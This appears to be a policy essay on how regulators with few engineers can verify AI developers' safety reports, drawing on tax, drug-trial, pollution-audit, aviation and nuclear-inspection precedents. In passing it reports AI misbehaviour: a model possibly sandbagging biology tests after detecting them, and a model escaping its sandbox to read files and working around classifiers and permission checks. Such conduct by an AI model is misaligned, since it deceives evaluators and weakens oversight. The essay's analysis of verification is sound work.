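# Verifying AI developers' safety reports when the checking body lacks technical staff and data

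## What developers report and what it would take to check it

A safety self-report is any statement an AI developer makes about its models' risks, its safeguards, its incidents or its compliance with rules. Developers publish some self-reports on their websites and send others to a government office. These reports supply most of the evidence on whether the strongest AI models are safe, because the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have the models before anyone else and run most of the tests. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

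A checking body is the organisation that receives a developer's self-report and must judge it. Many public checking bodies have no engineers and no access to the models. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics how the state should govern AI, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered with the principle "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Verifying a claim means testing it against evidence that the claimant did not select. This takes more resources than trusting the claim, and the amount depends a good deal on what the developer has claimed.

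### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has one threshold (CB-1) for a model that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold (CB-2) applies to a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company placed its GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

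A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report test results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), false statements, mental health and how well the models follow restrictions.

A risk report covers a company's models together and presents an argument about them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment (the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend) and lists the argument's limitations. An incident report describes something that went wrong, and may be a separate document or one paragraph of a system card. A compliance statement explains how the company meets its legal duties. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for regimes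 including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

These forms overlap, and a single system card can contain every type of claim a checker will meet, so sorting the claims is more useful than sorting the documents.

### Five kinds of claim

Developers base claims about what a model can do on tests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of crashes in the Firefox 147 browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. To verify a figure like that, a checker needs the model with its safeguards off, the tasks, the transcripts and the grading code. The checker also needs a record of elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, training and computing time to draw out the model's full ability, and which can affect the score. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript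 engine, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 of 16 intermediate goals in one uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 when the test software told it to keep trying after it stopped early.

That gap is small, but testers can also disagree about whether a capability rose or fell. The blogger thezvi recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight regression for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model detected the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is a guess, though OpenAI did report more signs that the model detected when it was being tested. A low score on a dangerous skill therefore needs more checking than a high one, because it can result from poor elicitation as easily as from real inability.

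Safeguard claims describe how well filters and other barriers stop misuse. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both statements can be true, since the older filters stopped a lot of harmless work, but a weaker filter would also block fewer requests. To determine whether the filter became more accurate or weaker, a checker needs a sample of the requests that now get through, labels from someone other than the developer, and the logs of attempts to break the filter.

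Claims about procedures are harder to check by testing a model, because a company's practices leave few traces in the model's answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring during internal use and further protections at release. Evidence that the company follows this routine would come from dated approvals, monitoring logs and the recollections of staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors see non-public information, including governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power.

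Developers also report what has gone wrong. Anthropic discloses in the Mythos 5.1 card that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files beyond it, which the company rated "low severity". It also reports that the model worked around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A checker would want the raw logs, the severity criteria, the share of activity that was monitored and the list of alarms that staff dismissed. Outsiders can do such work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists on its *Featured Research* page its August 2026 investigation of how AI agents reasoned and collaborated in the hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

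The last kind concerns how much AI already speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for this, and in the card for Mythos 5.2 the company judged that using the model did not double its rate of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the company's estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and objects that this interval cannot rule out a doubling. METR had just estimated about 1.9 times and possibly 3, though for a later internal model. One day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed.

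The company holds nearly all the evidence on pace. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* names internal test suites, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey. Even with full access, reviewers could disagree about what the evidence shows. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this figure that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. His inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

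### Four things that people call checking

A clerk with a list of due dates and required headings can confirm that a developer filed a report. A patient reader can check it for consistency by comparing its parts with each other, with earlier reports and with the safety framework. The reader also has to know which thresholds applied when, because Anthropic, for example, changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons between one risk report and the next.

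Verifying a safety report requires checking it against the developer's records, because some errors can't be found by reading the report alone. In a correction log entry dated 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected two errors in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. The summary had rated alignment risk "low" where Section 2.4 had "very low", which any careful reader could have caught. The card had also described a change in the grading of a test named BenchCAD that the published runs did not yet include. Because that description was consistent and plausible, only the run records could reveal the error.

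Verified facts alone cannot settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. A checker can verify the incidents, but how much doubt the public should accept is a political question. A body without engineers has as much standing to answer it as the company does, provided that it has the facts.

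Verifying a safety report means checking whether its statements are true (correctness) and whether it includes everything it should (completeness), since an accurate report can still mislead badly by leaving things out. A checker can test correctness by sampling statements from the report and tracing them back to the records. Testing completeness requires starting with a full list of tests, alarms and decisions and checking which are missing from the report, because the report doesn't list its own omissions. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

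### What a checking body needs

How much of a safety report a checking body can verify depends on whether it has staff who can judge the evidence, access to data and models, legal power to demand that access, and enough time before the decision. Staff and access together make up its technical review capacity.

Skilled staff can learn a surprising amount from reading a report. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A main piece of evidence was a staff survey, which had problems with its sample size, level of detail and framing of questions. METR also knew from its own research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. A reviewer without this expertise would have seen only the survey's reassuring result. A body that lacks such staff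 can still confirm that the report was filed, look for contradictions, preserve the document and pay an expert to read it.

Without access to data and models, even excellent staff can only find flaws in the argument. METR showed that the survey was weak evidence about risk, but not whether the risk was high or low. Staff in this position can still test the public version of the model and send the developer pointed questions.

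Legal power matters because developers can otherwise refuse access. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which grade audits partly by how little the auditor relies on the company's word. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power." Without legal power, a checking body can still request access and publish any refusal. If it has legal power but no engineers, it can at least secure the records and give them to someone who understands them.

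Outsiders most easily overlook the need for time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release. NPR reports that SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then received only four, although 20 or more are often necessary under the voluntary standard it follows. A finding that arrives after a release comes too late to inform it, but can still support a correction, a penalty or stricter conditions on the next model.

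### One sentence from a system card

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable, the public version, has filters against cybersecurity misuse. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a classifier, a separate language model. The classifier combines the probe's output with its own assessment to decide whether to block the exchange. Under a chart of the filters' performance, Anthropic writes, "Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers fully saturate this evaluation."

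The chart measures recall, the number of harmful examples that the filters flagged divided by the number of harmful examples in the test. To saturate a test is to reach the top of its scale. In plain words, then, the filters caught all or practically all of the examples that Anthropic had collected. Behind the sentence lie these records, tests and decisions, which a reader of the card cannot inspect:

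- The examples themselves, with their origin. Their number matters too: zero misses in 100 randomly drawn examples is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, and zero in 3,000 with about 0.1%.
- Any overlap between test and training data. Anthropic trained the classifiers on a collection of harmful exchanges and added attacks from its own automated testers. If the test examples came from the same stock, a near-perfect score is no surprise.
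- The labels, meaning who or what declared each example harmful and how often a second judge would disagree. In two neighbouring tests on real traffic, a language model did the grading.
- The decision on where harm begins. Anthropic wrote the categories, and it chose to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities while blocking the same search in compiled programs. Once a developer declares an activity permissible, letting it through no longer counts as a miss.
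- The settings at which the probe escalates and the classifier blocks, and proof that customers get the version that Anthropic tested.
- The result for each example. Overall recall pools the categories, so failures in a small one can disappear.
- Earlier runs, including discarded versions of the filter and any harder test that the company left out.
- The full logs of deliberate attacks. Anthropic covers evasion separately and concludes that jailbreaking is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".
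- Harmful exchanges that passed the filters in real use after release.
- The release decision: who accepted this score, and what score would have delayed the launch.

The word "saturate" also deserves some suspicion. Anthropic retired a different cybersecurity test, CyberGym, from the same card because models had saturated it, and classed a result on political influence campaigns as inconclusive partly because that evaluation appeared saturated. Likewise, a test on which the filters score full marks cannot show whether they are barely adequate or have a wide safety margin. The sentence may well be correct and still be of little use to a checking body.

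Some of the missing items are ordinary business records. A lawyer with the power to demand documents could obtain and understand the list of runs, the date of the deployed version and the name of the person who approved the release. But checking whether the test examples leaked into the training data requires an engineer with access to both datasets.

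## How self-reporting has performed in other fields when the checker was weak

Tax offices, drug regulators and nuclear inspectors have long relied on self-reports, and many of them lacked the data, staff or powers to judge them. In a few fields, somebody later compared the reports with the truth. Danish tax officials had no independent data on part of people's income. American health agencies did not enforce a reporting deadline, and Indian pollution auditors depended on the factories that hired them. The US aviation regulator had too few engineers for the Boeing 737 MAX, and nuclear inspectors in Iraq could examine only what the government had declared. Researchers and parliaments rarely investigate reporting systems that work, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often self-reporting fails. They are still good evidence of how it fails and what helps.

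### Danish income tax

Danish employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority, and banks report interest. For this income, the taxpayer's return mostly repeats figures the authority already has. The authority often learns of other income, such as a small business's revenue, only from the taxpayer.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used this split to find out what people declare when nobody else has reported the figure. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest.

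Danish tax auditors found that taxpayers left out well under 1% of the income that a third party had also reported, but about two-fifths of the income that no third party reported. Overall evasion was only about 2%, because third parties report roughly 95% of Danish income. The share of a taxpayer's income that nobody else reported explained much more of the evasion than the taxpayer's personal traits did. A good part of the apparent honesty of Danish taxpayers therefore comes from having no opportunity to cheat.

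The following year the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves. Both the letters and the previous year's audits raised the income that people self-reported. Neither affected third-party reported income, nearly all of which people were already declaring.

A computer can compare a tax return with an employer's report, with very little human judgement. Auditing income that no employer reports takes skilled people, and even they miss a lot. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) describes random audits as good at finding unreported self-employment income and abuse of tax credits, but unsuited to detecting evasion by the very rich. The samples include too few of them, and tracing sophisticated evasion through lawyers and financial intermediaries would take far more resources than a random audit programme has. A low evasion rate from random audits is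 therefore reliable evidence about simple cheating but weak evidence about sophisticated evasion.

### Clinical trial results in the United States

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. Results are usually due one year after the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day from sponsors that miss the deadline.

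Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre measured how often sponsors complied in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). They downloaded the register and wrote software to work out which trials had results due and when. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted them on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, which suggests that some of the failures came from disorganisation rather than a wish to hide bad results. Compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018, and the FDA had not fined anyone.

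In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health whose results were due in 2019 or 2020, and found that only about half had met the reporting requirement. The institutes had kept funding new research by sponsors that had not met it.

The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. It had earlier sent several dozen preliminary letters, and most sponsors that received one then posted their results. Because the FDA chose the recipients, this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the effect seems to have been large and a letter costs very little.

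Three researchers with a script could detect every missed deadline in the register, so lack of expertise cannot explain why the agencies failed to enforce the deadlines. They had the list and the legal power to act on it, and used neither. The count of missed deadlines also measures only whether results were posted on time, and a sponsor can post wrong results on time.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

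In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how well an existing system of outside factory audits worked in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a 1996 court order, plants with high pollution potential must hire a certified audit firm every year. The firm visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, though the system's safeguards look strict on paper. Audit teams need relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false readings.

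Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants under the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 on average, and an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300). Some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements at those prices. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so it reviewed them only as a formality.

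The researchers and the board then changed the system for a random half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The changes came as one package:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
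- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how the old system performed, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants that had kept it. For suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. The difference is hard to explain as honest error. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, so the audits hid good performance as well as bad. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors made up figures just under the limit even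 for very clean plants because this saved the cost of measuring.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely reported compliance. The new system cut this to roughly 5%. The improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms, because firms that worked under both systems simultaneously reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

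About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues connect this with the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had disconnected water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. If the regulator had never acted on reports, the same reform might have produced honest readings without reducing pollution.

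The plants received every change together, so the experiment cannot show which changes caused the effect. The researchers have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take both the higher pay and a bribe. If repeat readings were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again.

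The reform did not reduce missing reports. Each year about 30% of the plants under the new system filed no audit, roughly the same share as before the experiment, although some had closed or claimed to be exempt. Honest auditors can improve the reports that plants file, but someone else has to find the plants that don't file.

### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, a new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has long let manufacturers do part of the checking. Under Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees examine the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people when the 737 MAX went through certification between 2012 and 2017, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen. According to the inspector general of the US Department of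 Transportation, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, and almost nine in ten by late 2016.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6 in the earlier design. The inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents that described the change. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

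The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020, after its own investigation, that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

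A larger FAA staff would have helped, but the committee also found evidence of problems other than understaffing. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Hiring engineers is of limited use if a checking body's managers can set aside their findings at the company's request.

After the crashes, the FAA took back work it had delegated. Its own engineers and pilots spent much of the 20-month grounding reviewing the redesigned software, which now compares two sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down against the pilot. In December 2020 Congress made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and banned managers from interfering with those employees. The inquiries show what the FAA did not know,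 but without a comparison group like the one in Gujarat, they cannot prove that a better-staffed FAA would have found the flaw in time.

### Declared sites in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. As the treaty requires, it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check it. Inspectors came about twice a year, mainly to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they compared the material at agreed points with Iraq's records. They found no sign that any was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium and design a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

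The IAEA's agreement with Iraq allowed "special inspections" beyond the routine ones, and these might have helped, but the agency had never used that clause to visit an undeclared site there. It had little information to base a request on, and governments understood its job as checking declarations.

After its defeat in the Gulf War, Iraq had to let inspectors visit sites it had not declared, under a Security Council resolution of April 1991. The inspectors also had intelligence from other governments to guide them. In June, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, they photographed lorries leaving a military site with calutrons, which are large electromagnetic devices for separating uranium isotopes. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and in September inspectors seized documents on weapon design. Within about six months, they had found more than years of routine visits had.

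Iraq's declared nuclear material was also at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and use it in a weapon before inspectors could stop it. The IAEA's accounts of the fuel had been accurate at each visit, but the plan relied on the months between visits. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995.

The IAEA's governing board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries that accept it report on far more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but accepting one is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its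 version in 2021.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The five cases partly support them. The main difficulty is that many AI risks lack the agreed units and settled methods used to measure income, due dates, soot and uranium.

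The Gujarat result owed a lot to standardized measurement. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets as the auditors, with the same technology and standard procedures, so when the auditors' figures came out systematically lower, false reporting was the only plausible explanation. But two teams that test an AI model for dangerous biological skills may write different questions, give the model different tools and stop at different points. OpenAI and Sequitur Research could get opposite results on GPT-6.2 Astra without either misreporting anything. Paying AI auditors for agreement with a second tester might backfire, since they could earn the bonus by copying that tester's method and missing the same things.

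It also helped to have many readings, because pollution varies from day to day. One mismatch between an auditor's reading and a college's proves little, and the bias appeared only in averages over many readings. There are only a few frontier developers, and each releases a handful of major models a year, so a checking body would have to sample within each company, for instance by having someone regrade a few hundred randomly chosen test transcripts. This would reveal careless or generous grading, but not whether the test measures the danger in question.

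AI evidence also goes out of date faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust a model and the software around it. Airliners change much more slowly, yet key FAA engineers still missed the expansion of MCAS in 2016.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the checking in nine auditing systems, nearly all of them American. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly hurt third parties, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The paper considers the most safety-critical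 tests of AI models more like aviation and recommends that governments take part in them directly.

Stein and colleagues describe what governments do, which may differ from what works. They acknowledge that they did not measure the effectiveness of any of the nine systems, and some of their measures are rough. For example, they gauge the uncertainty of an industry's risks by the length of its international standards and the share still in development. The 737 MAX also fits their scheme poorly, because a law can make a public body responsible for a judgement that it lacks the staff to make. Aviation is among the sectors where they find the most public involvement, yet the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to the manufacturer.

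Several of these lessons apply to AI because they do not require anyone to measure an AI risk. The clearest comes from the clinical trial register. A clerk with a list of due dates can spot a missing AI report too, but this helps only if the office is then willing to publish the developer's name, send the letter and impose the fine.

The Danish lesson applies in part to AI developers. Other organisations hold records of some of what developers report, such as how much computing power they rented, when a model became available to customers and how many days an outside tester had with it. A checking body can compare developers' claims with those records, much as a tax office compares a return with a payslip. Nobody outside the company holds a similar record of how dangerous a model is or how many internal alarms staff dismissed. If developers behave at all like Danish taxpayers, their errors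 and omissions will be concentrated in the claims that no one else can contradict, and a body with a small budget should spend it on checking those claims.

Auditor independence probably matters more for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, an auditor who wanted to please the client had to invent a number, and a repeat reading could expose it. An AI auditor can please the client without writing anything false, by choosing a test less likely to find problems or giving the model less time. Some proposals for AI auditors would copy Gujarat's random assignment and central payment, which remove part of the motive to please the client. But these measures work less well without a reliable repeat measurement, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

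Plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor would come and could run their pollution controls harder that day, so the researchers had to allow for this. AI testers face a more awkward version of the problem because the model itself may detect the test.

The 737 MAX case is the closest of the five to AI because so much depended on engineering judgement. The assumption that pilots react within four seconds resembles the assumptions in an AI safety report about how skilled an attacker will be or how quickly staff will notice a misbehaving model. A reader without technical training can at least ask what evidence supports such an assumption, whether any test contradicted it, and what has changed since the company wrote its safety assessment. These questions do not replace engineers, and the company may not answer truthfully, but its answers will be on record.

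Omissions from a declaration are harder to find with AI than with uranium. An enrichment plant needs buildings, power and special equipment, and it leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. An unreported test result may exist only as a file on the company's computers, where physical sampling can't detect it. A checking body would need access to the logs of what the company ran and some assurance that the logs are complete.

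A weak checking body can immediately copy the IAEA's practice of matching its conclusions to what it was able to check. For a country with only the older type of agreement, the agency concludes that the *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use if the Additional Protocol is in force and the agency's evaluation has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. A body that has seen only the tests a developer chose to hand over can likewise state that it reviewed the declared tests.

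## What AI reporting laws let authorities check, and with what staff

By the end of 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that make frontier developers file safety self-reports with a public authority. Confidential reports go to the disaster agency in California, the financial regulator in New York, and, in the EU, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Only the EU's law gives the authority a right to test the models. Britain and the US federal government have set up institutes whose engineers can test models, but no law requires developers to give them access.

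### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and explains how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

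Developers send other documents privately to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they notify the office of, large developers also send Cal OES a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

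California exempts both incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. This is reasonable, since an incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. But it also means that rivals, academics and bloggers like thezvi can't scrutinize the summaries as they do published system cards. If Cal OES staff can't judge a summary, probably nobody outside the company will. The summaries also cover unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

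Cal OES mostly coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It has technical staff because it houses California's cybersecurity centre, but defending state networks is a different job from judging whether a biology test drew out a model's full ability. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not let it demand test transcripts, question a developer's employees or run the model. Cal OES can pass incident reports to other state agencies or the federal government, which helps if they have staff who understand the reports better.

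Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for each one. It applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, breaches of the developer's own framework, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so the Attorney General needs evidence of what the company knew at the time.

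The Attorney General can subpoena some of that evidence under general powers to investigate violations of state law. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. A lawyer who suspects a false statement can therefore find out what was redacted. However, the lawyer needs a reason for suspicion first, and SB 53 provides no routine inspections that would uncover one.

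*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and the law "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That is a generous reading of the statute's text. SB 53 requires the documents and makes lying in them illegal, but authorities can test a claim against the company's own records only through a lawsuit or the investigation before one. The report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It is fairer to judge SB 53 by that aim, although unchecked evidence is a weak basis for policy.

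It is unclear how many people at Cal OES can read the filings critically. At least one can, because Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report while at Oxford, has since joined the office. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write it, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, went to OpenAI. The state and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small group of people, and the companies pay better.

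There is little public record yet. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Cal OES must produce annual incident reports starting in January 2027, but these will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers will learn more about the number of filings than about their accuracy.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble California's SB 53, so a large developer can use the same safety framework and model reports in both states. New York's law is stricter in a few places, including its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and its maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Attorney General brings the cases.

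The bigger difference is that a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will receive the filings. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it already employs examiners who review companies' records. Since 2017 it has also enforced a cybersecurity rule that requires firms to certify their compliance every year. Developers will have to register with the AI office, which can write rules and must report on its work annually.

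The department charges the banks and insurers it supervises for the cost of supervision, and the RAISE Act extends this arrangement to AI developers. A checking body with its own income can plan to hire specialists, even if state salaries will put off many of them. But the act does not give the office a right to test models. The office's examiners could become good at checking claims about procedures, such as whether the right person approved a release and when, but they would still have to take the developer's word on what the model can do.

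The office has no track record, and its eventual size is unknown. Ziosi reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. If more states copy the filing duties without paying for staff to read the reports, developers will send the same report to several offices that may all be unable to test it.

### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

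According to the European Commission, providers use a secure platform called EU SEND to notify the AI Office that a model has reached the systemic-risk category, ask it to reconsider that classification, and report incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also send their safety framework and a report on each model. The code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

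Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information beyond these documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, lets it demand the technical documentation that the law makes providers keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. A provider can answer through lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

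Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

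The article leaves open how much access a developer has to give, and a reluctant one could have offered the same interface that paying customers use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) closes most of that gap. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August 2026. Its main provisions on access are these:

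- The Commission can request the model's weights (the numbers that training produced, which amount to the model itself), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs.
- Access can go as far as anything the company's own employees have, which would include versions without the public safeguards.
- The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a developer cannot comply on paper while slowing the tests to a crawl.
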